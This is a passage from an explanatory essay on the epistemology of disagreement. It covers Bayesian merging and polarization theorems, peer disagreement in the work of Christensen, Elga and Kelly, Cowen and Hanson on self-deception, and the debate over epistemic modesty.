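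White's challenge then also applies to the standards themselves, since the juror may have acquired hers by accident. Hanson raises a similar question about priors. Schoenfield answers that learning about such an accident should worry a person if it suggests that she has responded irrationally to her evidence. If it only explains how she got one rational set of standards instead of another, she may keep her belief. Hanson would ask why she trusts her standards more than those she might have had, but Schoenfield denies that a rational person needs to answer from a neutral position.

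In *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2014), Thomas Kelly gave a different reason to reject uniqueness, based on William James's observation that people want both to believe truths and to avoid errors. These aims can conflict, so someone who cares more about finding truths may reasonably believe a claim on evidence that leads a more cautious person to suspend judgment. This explains differences in what people believe better than it explains differences in the probabilities they assign. If both people think a drug is 75% likely to work, one may believe it works and the other may suspend judgment, but they do not disagree in Aumann's sense.

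Another objection to uniqueness is that mixed evidence rarely seems to support exactly 75% rather than 74%. Lederman describes a version of uniqueness that allows for this, in which the evidence determines a range of probabilities and every fully rational person adopts the whole range. It is harder to say which prior, or set of priors, is right, because several can look neutral, as with the urn and the emeralds. Defenders of uniqueness can reply that a correct prior may exist even if nobody knows how to write it down, but then people who disagree could not use it to check their answers.

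Suppose the two pharmacologists have shared all their evidence, but one still estimates 75% and the other 60%. Uniqueness for exact probabilities implies that at least one of them is less than fully rational, but not which one. Permissivism allows both to be fully rational and keep their estimates. It does not guarantee that they are, because evidence that permits both 60% and 75% might still rule out 5%.

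If both are rational, they will also be willing to bet with each other at the right price. Neither would bet against the drug at even odds, because both think it probably works. But suppose one pays the other $67 for a ticket worth $100 if the drug works. The buyer, who thinks the chance of that is 75%, expects to make $8, and the seller, who thinks it is 60%, expects to make $7. Permissivists have to accept that two fully rational people with the same evidence could make this trade, each believing that the other has made a bad deal.

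## Shared evidence that fails to bring people together

The pharmacologists who still disagree after sharing all their evidence could run more trials. Many Bayesians hope that enough shared evidence will make differences in people's priors unimportant, whatever caused them. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, call this the optimistic thesis about learning. They quote a 1963 paper by Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage, which gives the merging of opinions as one reason people call empirical research "objective".

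Shared evidence does bring people together in simple cases, where they agree from the start about what it indicates. In the earlier drug example, Alice and Bob agree that each recovery triples the odds that the drug is good and each failure divides them by three. Suppose Alice starts out 50% confident that the drug is good and Bob 20%. Once recoveries outnumber failures by five, the odds have grown by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. Alice is then at 99.6% and Bob at 98.4%, so the gap has fallen from 30 percentage points to about 1.

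### The merging theorem

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* contrasts their setting, in which people have different priors and common information, with Aumann's, in which people have a common prior and private information.

Alice and Bob watch the same endless series of observations, and each assigns a probability to every event involving those observations. The theorem requires that whenever one of them gives an event a positive probability, the other does too. As Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, they agree on what events are possible. They may disagree as much as they like about how probable those events are.

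To measure their disagreement, take the largest gap between their probabilities for any event A:

d = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)|

Here P stands for Alice's current probabilities and Q for Bob's. Blackwell and Dubins proved that, if their condition holds, Alice and Bob each assign probability 1 to d shrinking towards zero as observations continue.

The proof compares how well the two have predicted the data. Let Z be the probability that Bob originally gave to everything observed so far, divided by the probability that Alice gave to it. If they keep making very different predictions, new data will keep favouring one over the other, and Z will keep moving. But the condition implies that Z settles to a fixed positive value. At every stage, d is half the average size of the proportional change in Z that Alice still expects, so d must go to zero as Z settles.

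People can fail the condition even when they agree on which finite series of observations are possible. Suppose Alice is certain that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and Bob is certain that the chance is 60%. Both accept that any finite run of tosses could happen. But Alice gives a probability of 1 to the claim that half of all tosses will be heads in the long run, and Bob gives it 0, so no number of tosses will change either person's mind.

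The theorem also sets no limit on how long merging takes. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic, who initially gives heads an 11% chance, and an optimist, who gives it 89%. The coin really lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, the two differ by only about 1 percentage point on the next toss, but d has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. For example, they are still 23 points apart on whether the long-run share of heads will exceed a figure close to 64%. By QuantEcon's approximation, it would take nearly 14,000 tosses to reduce this gap to 5 points. (Strictly, a different theorem guarantees that this pair will merge, because both gave a share of exactly 65% a probability of zero.)

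People with more extreme priors take longer to agree. If Bob had begun at odds of a million to one against the drug, recoveries would have to outnumber failures by 13 before he thought the drug was more likely than not to be good. However many observations two people share, some pair of priors meets Blackwell and Dubins's condition and still leaves them far apart. Also, d doesn't have to shrink steadily, so people who will eventually agree can move further apart first.

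### One report, two conclusions

Suppose Alice and Bob both give a drug a 50% chance of working, then read the same favourable report from its manufacturer. Alice raises her estimate because she thinks companies mostly publish such reports about drugs that work. Bob lowers his because he thinks a company with a good drug would leave the testing to independent researchers, and that it praises its own drug mainly when it expects them to find no benefit.

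| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the report if the drug works | 80% | 30% |
| Probability of the report if it does not | 20% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 1/2 |
| Odds after reading the report | 4 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Posterior | 80% | 33% |

Alice and Bob began in agreement, saw the same evidence and ended 47 points apart, though both followed Bayes' rule. More reports could widen the gap. If both treat a second report of the same kind as independent of the first, Alice moves to 94% and Bob to 20%.

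Nielsen and Stewart show exactly when evidence has this effect. Evidence drives two people further apart on a claim when the likelihood ratio is above 1 for the person who gives the claim the higher probability and below 1 for the other. If they start with equal probabilities, the ratio can be above 1 for either person, as long as it is below 1 for the other. The rule also covers a long series of reports, because any finite series can be treated as a single event.

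The different likelihood ratios don't have to come from distrust. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two polling experts forecast an election in which two parties each run two candidates.

| Candidate | Party | First expert's prior | Second expert's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Red | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| 3 | Blue | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 4 | Blue | 1/4 | 1/6 |

At first, one expert gives the Red party a 5/12 chance of winning and the other gives it 7/12. Then both learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their parties' primaries. The first expert thinks Red has picked its weaker candidate and Blue its stronger one, so she lowers Red's chance to 1/3. The second thinks Red has picked the strongest candidate of all, and raises it to 2/3.

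Some disagreements will appear whatever the evidence turns out to be. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that a sealed box contains a red ball, and Bob thinks there is a 90% chance. Before tossing a fair coin, both give a 50% chance to the claim that either the coin will land heads and the ball is red, or the coin will land tails and the ball is not red. If the coin lands heads, Alice moves to 10% and Bob to 90%. If it lands tails, Alice moves to 90% and Bob to 10%. They were already 80 points apart about the ball, and the toss only made that disagreement relevant to another claim. But Nielsen and Stewart also give an example in which d rises, from 7/24 to 1/3.

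Psychologists have observed this kind of polarization. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues, people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters crime read the same set of conflicting studies, and each side became more confident. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) gives a more recent example, the 2018 US Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford accused Brett Kavanaugh, a Supreme Court nominee, of sexual assault and he denied it. The share of people unsure whom to believe fell from 42% in a poll before the hearing to 22% in a poll after it. Afterwards, 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh.

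In 1982, the psychologists Lee Ross and Craig Anderson wrote that no imaginable rational strategy would lead people to respond to evidence as Lord's participants did. The examples above refute that claim, but they do not show that the participants, or the people polled, reasoned well, because nobody recorded what evidence those people had expected to see if they were wrong.

### Polarization with unlimited evidence

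Nielsen and Stewart also consider people who have endless shared evidence but do not quite meet Blackwell and Dubins's condition. They still assume that Bob considers possible every finite series of observations that Alice does, and that the full series would settle every question. They prove that Alice must then be certain that d will go to either 0 or 1. She cannot expect it to settle at 0.6, for instance, or to rise and fall forever.

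Suppose Bob treats every possible bias of a coin as equally probable. Alice gives a 70% probability to the same view and 30% to the coin being exactly fair. Bob gives exact fairness a probability of zero, as he does every other exact value. Bob is certain that their opinions will merge. By Nielsen and Stewart's theorem, Alice gives merging a 70% chance and complete polarization a 30% chance. If they polarize, she becomes almost certain that the coin is exactly fair, while Bob still gives this a probability of zero.

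They would come to agree about the next toss in either case, since Bob's estimate would also approach 50% if the coin were fair. They would still disagree about whether the bias is exactly 50% or merely very close, which no finite number of tosses can settle. Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality does not require people to agree about which events have zero probability, and that when there are enough possibilities, everyone has to assign zero to some of them. This is a good objection to the claim that rationality guarantees eventual agreement. It matters less for people whose evidence is always finite, since they can polarize even when they agree about which events have zero probability.

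### When people are unsure what the evidence indicates

Even if Alice and Bob satisfy Blackwell and Dubins's condition, they may still disagree for a more practical reason. The theorem guarantees that they will agree about future observations, but they may want to know an underlying fact that those observations only indicate. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz show in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (2006) that people who are uncertain how informative their evidence is may never agree about the underlying fact.

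For example, suppose Alice and Bob both expect that 70% of trial reports will normally be favourable if a drug works, and 30% if it does not. If the drug works, they allow a 10% chance that the trials are too crude to detect the benefit, in which case only 30% of reports will be favourable. If it does not work, they allow a 10% chance that companies are hiding their failures, in which case 70% will be favourable.

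Of thousands of reports, 70% are favourable. Either the drug works and the trials are sound, or it does not work and companies are hiding failures. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 10%, or 9. Alice's probability rises from 50% to 90%, and Bob's rises from 20% to 69%.

Alice and Bob already know the long-run share of favourable reports, and both give the next report a 70% chance of being favourable, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem leads one to expect. They would learn nothing more about whether the drug works from another million reports, so the difference between their priors would remain. Similarly, people who expect the same future test scores from AI systems can disagree about what those scores mean.

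Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if two people give some probability to every level of informativeness the evidence could have, no amount of evidence will make them certain of the fact. If they interpret the evidence in the same way but start with different probabilities for the fact, they will never agree about it. They can know this in advance, which the 2006 paper describes as "agreement to eventually disagree". This is consistent with Aumann's theorem because they have no common prior. In the model, neither person treats the other's opinion as evidence.

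Even when people think they know which way evidence points, seeing more of it can make them unsure. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, give the example of a university president deciding on a promotion. She hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers there would impress her, and five would impress her more. But if the candidate had 2,000, she would start to doubt what she had heard about the journal.

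### Why a little uncertainty can be enough

The disagreement in the drug example is small when the exceptions are unlikely. If each exception has a 1% probability rather than 10%, Alice ends at 99% and Bob at 96%. But the 2016 paper shows that even a vanishingly small doubt about the evidence can leave a large disagreement.

Suppose Alice starts out 33% confident that the drug works, and Bob 67%. Alice expects 70% of reports to be favourable if the drug works and 30% if it does not, while Bob expects 75% and 25%. Each is 99% sure that the true share will be within one percentage point of their own figure. Each gives the remaining 1% to the reports being uninformative, in which case any share is equally likely whether or not the drug works.

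| Long-run share of favourable reports | Alice's final probability that the drug works | Bob's final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33% | Below 0.1% |
| 30% | Below 0.1% | 67% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 70% | Above 99.9% | 67% |
| 75% | 33% | Above 99.9% |

If the share is 70%, it matches Alice's expectations exactly, and she becomes almost certain that the drug works. Bob had considered 70% very improbable whether or not the drug works, so he concludes that the reports are uninformative and keeps his prior. Whatever the share is, they end at least 33 percentage points apart.

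Making the 1% smaller does not bring Alice and Bob together, because it makes Alice more confident both that she will learn the truth and that the reports will surprise Bob and leave his view unchanged. Bob thinks the same about her. To learn the truth, each person only needs their own model of the evidence to be right, but agreement also depends on how the other person reacts when their own model is wrong.

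Bob's reaction in this example is strange, because 70% is much closer to the 75% he expects from a drug that works than to the 25% he expects from one that doesn't. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that every model in which people are certain how to interpret evidence has a nearby model in which disagreement lasts, even if both people expect the same share. They do not prove that every small doubt has this effect.

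### When agreement returns

Agreement is guaranteed if both people are certain that the evidence points the right way. In the 2006 paper, this means that Alice and Bob are both sure that more than half of the reports will be favourable if the drug works, and fewer than half if it does not. They don't need to know the exact proportions or agree on them.

If they are not certain of this, whether they agree depends on how quickly they think the probability of a surprise falls as its size grows. When their uncertainty about the share follows a normal distribution, the probability falls very quickly. As the uncertainty shrinks, a surprise of 5 points becomes so much more probable than one of 45 that Bob takes a share of 70% as overwhelming evidence that the drug works, and he and Alice agree.

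Under a distribution with fatter tails, such as the Pareto distribution, large surprises remain relatively probable. In one such case, the likelihood ratio depends on the square of the ratio between the two distances. For Bob it is (45/5)², or 81, however small his uncertainty becomes. If he had started at 50%, he would stop at 98.8%, close to Alice's near-certainty. But if Alice had expected 60% and Bob 80%, a share of 60% would give him a ratio of only (40/20)², or 4, and he would stop at 80%. So in this more natural version of the example, Alice and Bob end up far apart only if they had expected quite different evidence.

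Acemoglu and colleagues also show that people can agree for a long time before they disagree. If there is little uncertainty about the evidence, a moderate number of reports gives only a rough estimate of the favourable share. At that stage, Alice and Bob both take a share of around 70% as a sign that the drug works. They start to disagree only when they have enough reports to tell 70% from 75%. For people with limited evidence, this period of agreement may matter more than what would happen with unlimited evidence.

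### Persuasion in an online forum

These models describe ideal reasoners. Freeborn and colleagues studied real arguments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a badge called a delta. The data covered 3,051 original posts and 293,297 comments by 34,911 people.

Freeborn and colleagues cut each discussion off at a random point and asked two versions of the language model Llama 3 how likely the poster was to change their mind. They also used language models to label replies for ten persuasive strategies, and estimated how each strategy was related to whether a delta was awarded. A positive coefficient in the table means a delta was more likely when a reply used the strategy.

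| Strategy | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 | Below 0.001 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 | Below 0.001 |
| Establishing credibility and authority | +0.07 | 0.298 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 | 0.029 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 | Below 0.001 |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | −0.48 | Below 0.001 |

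The other four strategies had no statistically significant relationship with success. The language models' own forecasts were poor, and were slightly less accurate than the simple reference forecast even after Freeborn and colleagues rescaled them.

Freeborn and colleagues suggest a Bayesian explanation, in which an argument's effect on someone's opinion depends on their background beliefs, including how much they trust the speaker. A direct attack may draw on the beliefs that divide the two people, as the manufacturer's report did for Alice and Bob. Making a concession first may bring some of those beliefs closer together.

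The explanation is plausible, because a concession can be evidence. A listener learns little about which points are sound from a critic who would defend all of them regardless of merit. If the critic gives up the weak ones, the listener has reason to take the rest more seriously. But a listener who simply likes polite people would respond in the same way, and the study's results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

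The study also cannot show that concessions cause people to change their minds, because critics may concede more often to posters who are already wavering or partly right. Posters on the forum have chosen to have their views challenged, and a delta does not record small changes of opinion. The label for logical reasoning does not distinguish good arguments from bad ones, so its negative coefficient is weak evidence that people resist good arguments. To judge whether the posters were rational, researchers would need to know how much each one trusted the critic and what evidence each one expected, before the exchange began, to see.

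## Mistakes in reasoning and the disagreement of peers

In most of the examples so far, people disagree even though they have all reasoned correctly, but real experts also make mistakes. The two pharmacologists could share a prior and all their evidence and still end up at 75% and 60% because one of them misread a table or overlooked a possibility. If neither can tell who made the mistake, each has to decide how much to trust her own reasoning over the other's.

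### People who would be Bayesians if they could

In *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003), Hanson considered people who want a perfect Bayesian's estimates but lack the computing power to work them out. He asked whether they could knowingly disagree because of a mixture of different information and unavoidable errors. His doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, contains an earlier version of the argument.

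In the model, each person's estimate is the perfect Bayesian estimate plus an error. The error can vary from state to state in any way, so the model covers almost any method of calculation. Hanson adds two modest requirements. First, people correct any general tendency to guess high or low that they notice in themselves, so each estimates her own average error at about zero. Second, at least one of them is "savvy", meaning her opinions are consistent with a simple consequence of the fact that people make errors.

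That consequence is easiest to derive when common knowledge is exact. Suppose Alice and Bob have a common prior, and it is common knowledge that she puts the chance that a drug works at 75% and he puts it at 60%. Let C be the set of states that the zigzag reaches, and let x be the probability that the prior gives to the drug working, given C. If both had reasoned perfectly, the proof of Aumann's theorem shows that both estimates would equal x. Their average errors over C are therefore:

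Alice's average error = 75% − x

Bob's average error = 60% − x

These differ by 15 percentage points whatever x is. Alice thinks her average error is zero, so she must conclude that Bob's is −15 points, while Bob thinks his is zero. They therefore disagree about Bob's average error by as much as they disagree about the drug.

This second disagreement is different in kind because it doesn't depend on what either person privately knows about the true state. Bob's average error is taken over the whole of C, so it is the same number in every state there. In principle, anyone with the prior and enough computing power could calculate it. Hanson compares this to two people who value a gold coin differently because they use different approximations to π, say 3.14 and 22/7. Each knows which one the other uses, and they already agree on the coin's dimensions and the price of gold, so no further fact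 about the coin would settle their dispute.

The general theorem allows for approximate agreement, with eight parameters for how far its assumptions may fail. When Hanson (1997) announced a first version on a mailing list, he concluded that disagreements "must be fundamentally about computation". According to the abstract of the published paper, the result only suggests that disagreements are not fundamentally due to different information. The weaker wording is easier to defend because the theorem assumes a common prior, and because working out x may be far too hard for anyone who could not solve the original problem.

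Even so, the theorem implies that Alice can't justify a lasting, acknowledged disagreement with Bob just by saying that she knows things he doesn't. If they share a prior, she also has to believe that his reasoning is worse than hers. Hanson leaves open whether both of them could rationally believe this about each other.

Cowen and Hanson give an informal reason for doubting it. A person's estimate depends on how she happened to approach the problem, including her style of analysis and what she had recently been thinking about. If she doesn't know which approach is most reliable, she would do better to average over several. Bob's opinion comes from a different approach, so it is useful to Alice even if he knows no facts that she doesn't.

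### The restaurant bill

Philosophers usually discuss this problem with an example from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five friends finish dinner, all see the bill, and agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Alice works out each share in her head and gets $43, while Bob gets $45. Over the many dinners they have had together, each has been right as often as the other.

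Bob is Alice's epistemic peer, meaning that before they disagreed, she judged him to be as well informed as she was and as likely to be right. Christensen thinks she should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43. This is an example of conciliationism, the view that learning of a peer's disagreement should move a person substantially toward the peer's opinion. On steadfast views, she may sometimes keep her original opinion.

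The probabilities support Christensen. Suppose Alice and Bob each get 5% of such sums wrong, their mistakes are independent, and they never make the same mistake. The chance that Alice is right and Bob is wrong is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%, and the reverse is equally likely. Both are wrong 0.25% of the time. Once they know that their answers differ, each has about a 49% chance of being right.

| Alice's error rate | Bob's error rate | Chance that $43 is right | Chance that $45 is right |
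|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 49% | 49% |
| 1% | 2% | 66% | 33% |
| 1% | 10% | 91% | 8% |

The second row shows that two people with nearly equal accuracy may not be peers. Alice is right 99% of the time and Bob 98%, so he makes twice as many mistakes, and when they disagree, she is about twice as likely to be right.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) states the general rule, which Elga calls the equal weight view. In the passage Sherman quotes, Elga says that a person facing disagreement should go back to the probability she would have given to being right before she thought the issue through, taking into account what she has since learned about the circumstances. For example, if Bob has had four glasses of wine, she can count that against him.

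Elga defends the rule with a case in which two friends who are equally good judges watch a series of horse races and often disagree about which horse won. If one of them could trust her own judgment every time, she could count each disagreement as probably her friend's mistake. After enough races, she would conclude, without ever having checked a result, that she was the better judge, which Elga considers absurd.

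### Judging the other person independently

Alice could try to avoid this conclusion by arguing that each share is $43, so Bob made a mistake when he said $45. But she could give the same argument if she were the one who had miscalculated. Christensen requires her to assess Bob's reliability without relying on the reasoning that led her to $43. She can consider his record, how carefully he worked and whether he was distracted.

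This independence requirement seems to go wrong when the other person's answer is ridiculous. Suppose Bob says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Alice should not give that figure a probability of one half. Elga argues that before doing the sum, Alice would have expected anyone who gave such an answer to be wrong. Christensen points out that Alice knows she is not joking or confused, but cannot be as sure about Bob.

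Bogardus, in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, supports equal weight but finds both explanations inadequate. He instead distinguishes between what people know through reports and what they grasp directly. This seems to fit the $450 case, since Alice can see at a glance that one person's share can't exceed the total. Relying on the distinction would be risky in harder cases, because people can feel that they directly grasp something false.

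Christensen's explanation works better when both people have checked carefully. Suppose Alice and Bob each say that they have repeated the sum with a calculator and got the same answer every time, but their answers still differ. The chance of an honest mistake is now perhaps one in a million for each of them. If Alice thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that Bob would joke about this, and knows that she is not joking herself, she can be about 99.8% sure that he is joking, without relying on her own sum.

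But if Bob is serious, he can apply the same reasoning to her. Both can then follow Christensen's requirement and stay confident, even though at least one of them is wrong. They still disagree because each has private information about their own sincerity that they can't convey to someone who doubts it.

### Kelly's reply

Kelly holds that the evidence people started with still counts after they discover a disagreement. An earlier paper of his, *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006), opens with questions such as whether Harry Truman decided to drop the atomic bomb partly to intimidate the Soviet Union. In it he took a strongly steadfast view, arguing that two peers' opposite opinions may offset each other as evidence, so that the answer depends on the original evidence.

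In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly gave more weight to other people's opinions. He accepted that when two judges watch the same horse race and disagree, both should suspend judgment. But he rejected the equal weight view as a general rule, because it treats someone who has reasoned well the same as someone who has reasoned badly.

Suppose a shared body of evidence supports a probability of 20%. Alice responds to it correctly and says 20%, while Bob misjudges it and says 80%. If they give each other's opinions equal weight, both might move to 50%. Kelly objects that this ignores the evidence, which still favours 20%. He thinks both should take account of the disagreement but end up closer to Alice's figure than to Bob's. If both had misjudged the evidence and said 80%, neither would seem to have a reason to change on the equal weight view, as if agreeing had made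 their opinion reasonable.

Conciliationists can answer that their rule only covers how to respond to a disagreement and does not repair earlier reasoning. Bob can respond correctly to Alice's opinion and still not be fully rational, because he misjudged the evidence.

Kelly's advice to stay closer to the view of whoever read the evidence correctly is also no use in practice to Alice or Bob, because they are equally confident that they did. At the restaurant, people who stick to their first answer whenever a peer disagrees will be wrong about half the time, and Kelly's rule will do no better if it leads both people to favour their own answers. He could reply that any instruction to follow the evidence has the same problem, since people who misread it don't know that they have. This is a fair point about what rationality is, but conciliation is still the better policy for someone who can't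 check who made the mistake.

The difference between the views also shrinks as more peers give their opinions. Kelly accepts that the combined judgment of many independent peers can outweigh one person's reading of the evidence. If Alice gets $43 and four friends each get $45 independently, she should think she has probably made a mistake.

### Conciliation about conciliationism

Weatherson observes that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position that many capable philosophers reject. If someone who accepts the view counts those philosophers as peers, then by the view's own standard she should become much less confident in it.

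This does not show that the view is false, because people can lack good grounds to believe something true, but it does make the view hard to follow. Suppose Alice drops to 50% confidence in the equal weight view and then disagrees with Bob about a drug. She might compromise by moving half as far as the view recommends, but that compromise is another rule, and her peers may disagree about it too.

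Elga answered the objection in *How to Disagree About How to Disagree* (2010) by arguing that people should conciliate on most subjects, but not about the correct response to disagreement. He defended this exception by comparing rules for forming beliefs to a consumer magazine that also reviews other consumer magazines. If the magazine rated a rival above itself, and the rival recommended a different toaster, its advice would be inconsistent. Elga concluded that any fundamental rule for forming beliefs has to endorse itself, so the exception for conciliationism is not arbitrary.

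Christensen is more willing to accept the uncomfortable result. He argues in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism* (2011) that many less conciliatory views face some of the same difficulties, because they too must explain how to respond to evidence that one's own thinking has gone wrong. He told the interview site 3:16 AM that he was significantly less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all excellent epistemologists accepted it, but suspected that he was slightly more confident than the view allowed.

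In the same interview, Christensen imagines someone who has excellent evidence that she has taken a certain drug. The drug makes people's beliefs wildly inaccurate, including their beliefs about how to avoid the inaccuracy. He admits he doesn't know what she should believe. Any theory that lets people doubt their own reasoning can face this problem, unless it exempts some reasoning from doubt, as Elga's does.

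### When a dispute covers a whole subject

At the restaurant, a good track record shows that Bob is Alice's peer. Many important disputes have no such record. Elga denies that the equal weight view then requires people to suspend judgment on almost every interesting question. It seems to require this because people have clever and well-informed friends who disagree with them.

Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether souls exist, what role rights play in ethics, and many related questions, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she does not expect Beth to be right about it. By his definition, Beth isn't Ann's peer on this subject, so Ann need not give Beth's view equal weight.

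This looks much like the mistake Elga warned against in the horse race example. Ann lowers her opinion of Beth's judgment because Beth keeps disagreeing with her, and Beth can do the same to Ann. Elga answers that if Ann also set aside her views on all the related questions, too little would remain to determine how reliable she should think Beth is. The judges at the races had independent reasons to consider themselves equally good, but Ann and Beth may have none.

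But a lack of independent evidence doesn't favour Ann. Suppose a reliable person answers 90% of yes-or-no questions on a subject correctly, and an unreliable one does no better than chance. Ann starts out 90% sure that she is reliable and 90% sure that Beth is, treating these as independent. They then compare answers to ten unrelated questions and disagree about nine.

Two reliable people would disagree about fewer than two of the ten on average, so Ann can be almost certain that at least one of them is unreliable. She would expect the same result whichever of them was unreliable, so her probability that Beth is reliable and her probability that she herself is reliable should both fall to about 47%.

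The fall is smaller if the questions are closely related. Beth's belief in souls might account for most of her other answers, and then Ann has found one large disagreement rather than nine. Ann also learns little if she could have predicted Beth's answers from Beth's politics. If Ann has already taken into account that half the country disagrees with her, meeting another member of that half gives her little reason to update.

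Christensen's 2011 paper also limits what independence requires. A person should conciliate to the extent that she has good independent reason to think the other is equally reliable, not just because she has no independent proof that the other is less reliable. Ann therefore doesn't have to treat every stranger as a peer, but this doesn't entitle her to full confidence in her own opinions. If she has no independent reason to trust Beth's judgment on abortion, she should ask whether she has independent reason to trust her own.

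### Are disagreements honest?

As the 1-in-100 and 2-in-100 error rates in the restaurant example show, people need to overrate themselves only slightly to keep disagreeing. If Alice thinks she makes half as many mistakes as Bob, and Bob thinks the reverse, each will remain about 66% confident in their own answer after they compare, even though they cannot both be right.

Cowen and Hanson think that most lasting disagreements arise this way. They mention a survey in which 94% of university professors considered themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field. Random influences, such as a person's mood when she first meets a topic, give people different opinions. Because each person assumes she reasons better than others, she doesn't correct for these influences.

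Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement dishonest, even if nobody is lying, when it arises mainly because people systematically break the standards of rationality they apply to others. They argue that people readily criticise a judge who hears a case in which he has an interest, or a manager who picks himself to give an important presentation. These complaints suggest that people disapprove of believing oneself superior without evidence. Yet they hold such beliefs themselves, usually without noticing, because they deceive themselves.

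Such beliefs can be useful. A salesman who believes in his product sells more of it, and scientists who are too optimistic about their projects may work harder. Several academics told Cowen and Hanson that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest or destroy their identity. Cowen and Hanson take these reactions as a sign that most people do not seek only the truth.

They also estimate how many people could be free of this fault. If a fraction f of N people are honest truth-seekers who accept the theory of disagreement, and each person has C long conversations with random others, the expected number of pairs who find each other and stop disagreeing dishonestly is

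f² × C × N / 2

If there are two million academics, each has a thousand conversations, and one in ten thousand is such a person, the formula gives ten pairs. Cowen and Hanson know of none, apart from cases with another obvious explanation, such as the agreement between a cult leader and a follower. They conclude that such people must be extremely rare or unable to recognise each other. This is weak evidence, since ten pairs could easily escape their notice. The argument is better at excluding larger numbers, since the formula would give 100,000 pairs if one academic in a hundred met the standard.

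The surveys don't prove irrationality on their own either. Professors may value different parts of the job, so each can reasonably rate herself highly by her own criteria. Psychologists have more direct evidence from studies in which people answer questions and say how confident they are. In a typical example from *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (Dorst 2020), only 60% of the answers people are 80% confident in are correct. Dorst argues that this can show irrational overconfidence under controlled conditions. But how the researchers chose the questions matters, because even a rational person will look overconfident on a test of unusually tricky ones.

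Cowen and Hanson's charge of dishonesty is therefore strongest against someone who cannot say why her judgment should be better than her opponent's, and weaker against someone who points to her track record, even if she is mistaken about it. People can also disagree without thinking their own judgment is better, for instance because they have different priors about the drug.

Cowen and Hanson suggest that readers who want to do better look for signs of self-deception, such as self-interest, emotional arousal and unwillingness to consider contrary arguments. A reader might then disagree only with people who show these signs more strongly than she does. Cowen and Hanson warn that self-deceivers will pick whichever signs favour them, and admit that they have no general method.

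### The debate over epistemic modesty

Writers in the rationalist and effective altruism communities have argued about how far to take this advice. Epistemic modesty is the view that people should give their own opinion little or no extra weight just for being theirs, and should usually defer to the experts.

Yudkowsky argues against modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). In one of his examples, he agreed with a group of economists that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, at enormous cost to the country. A modest person might think it absurd for an amateur to second-guess a central bank. Yudkowsky replies that the bank's decision-makers did not stand to profit personally from getting the policy right. By contrast, anyone who spots a mispriced share can make money by trading on it, so he would not expect to outguess the stock market.

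He therefore wants people to examine how a group reaches its opinions before deferring to it. He also rejects the argument that a person should distrust her reasoning because a deluded person would feel just as sure. He thinks that if she has a strong, specific reason to think she knows better, other people's disbelief may be only slight evidence against her.

Gregory Lewis defended a strong form of modesty the same year in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He recommends that in most cases people give almost no weight to the view they find most persuasive and instead adopt an idealised consensus of experts. He compares people's judgments to repeated measurements with imperfect instruments. Someone who owns one of many similar thermometers has no reason to prefer its reading just because it is hers.

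Lewis also warns against counting the same argument twice. If Alice defers to the pharmacologists but then raises her estimate because she finds one trial convincing, she is probably counting that trial twice, since they have likely read it too and taken it into account. She has a reason to depart from their consensus only if she has something that they lack or have failed to use.

Lewis distinguishes between the probability people would assign based on their own assessment of the arguments and the probability they assign after taking everyone else's opinion into account. They can argue for the first in a discussion and act on the second, so that they don't simply repeat each other.

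Both writers accept that expertise matters and that experts can be wrong. They disagree mainly about how well an outsider can tell when they are. Yudkowsky's test of incentives is useful but disputed, and people who want to reject a consensus can nearly always find a bad incentive somewhere. To show that she can tell when experts are wrong, an outsider would need to record every time she overruled them, including the times that turned out badly. A few successes chosen after the fact can't show this.

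Another argument on the Effective Altruism Forum is that people already defer to one another constantly without noticing. A pharmacologist who prides herself on thinking independently still relies on the laboratory that measured the blood samples, the statisticians who designed the software and the textbook from which she learned what the measurements mean. She could check only a tiny part of this herself, so the view she calls her own is largely a selection of other people's views.

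Nobody can do without deference, which weakens the idea that it is an abdication of responsibility. But this also creates a problem for modesty, because opinions that look independent may have a common source. Suppose five colleagues each tell Alice that a drug works, and she treats each opinion as tripling the odds. If they formed their opinions separately, the odds should grow by a factor of 243. If all five are repeating the same conference speaker, the odds should only triple, because she really has only one opinion.

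## Combining forecasts and why agreement is not accuracy

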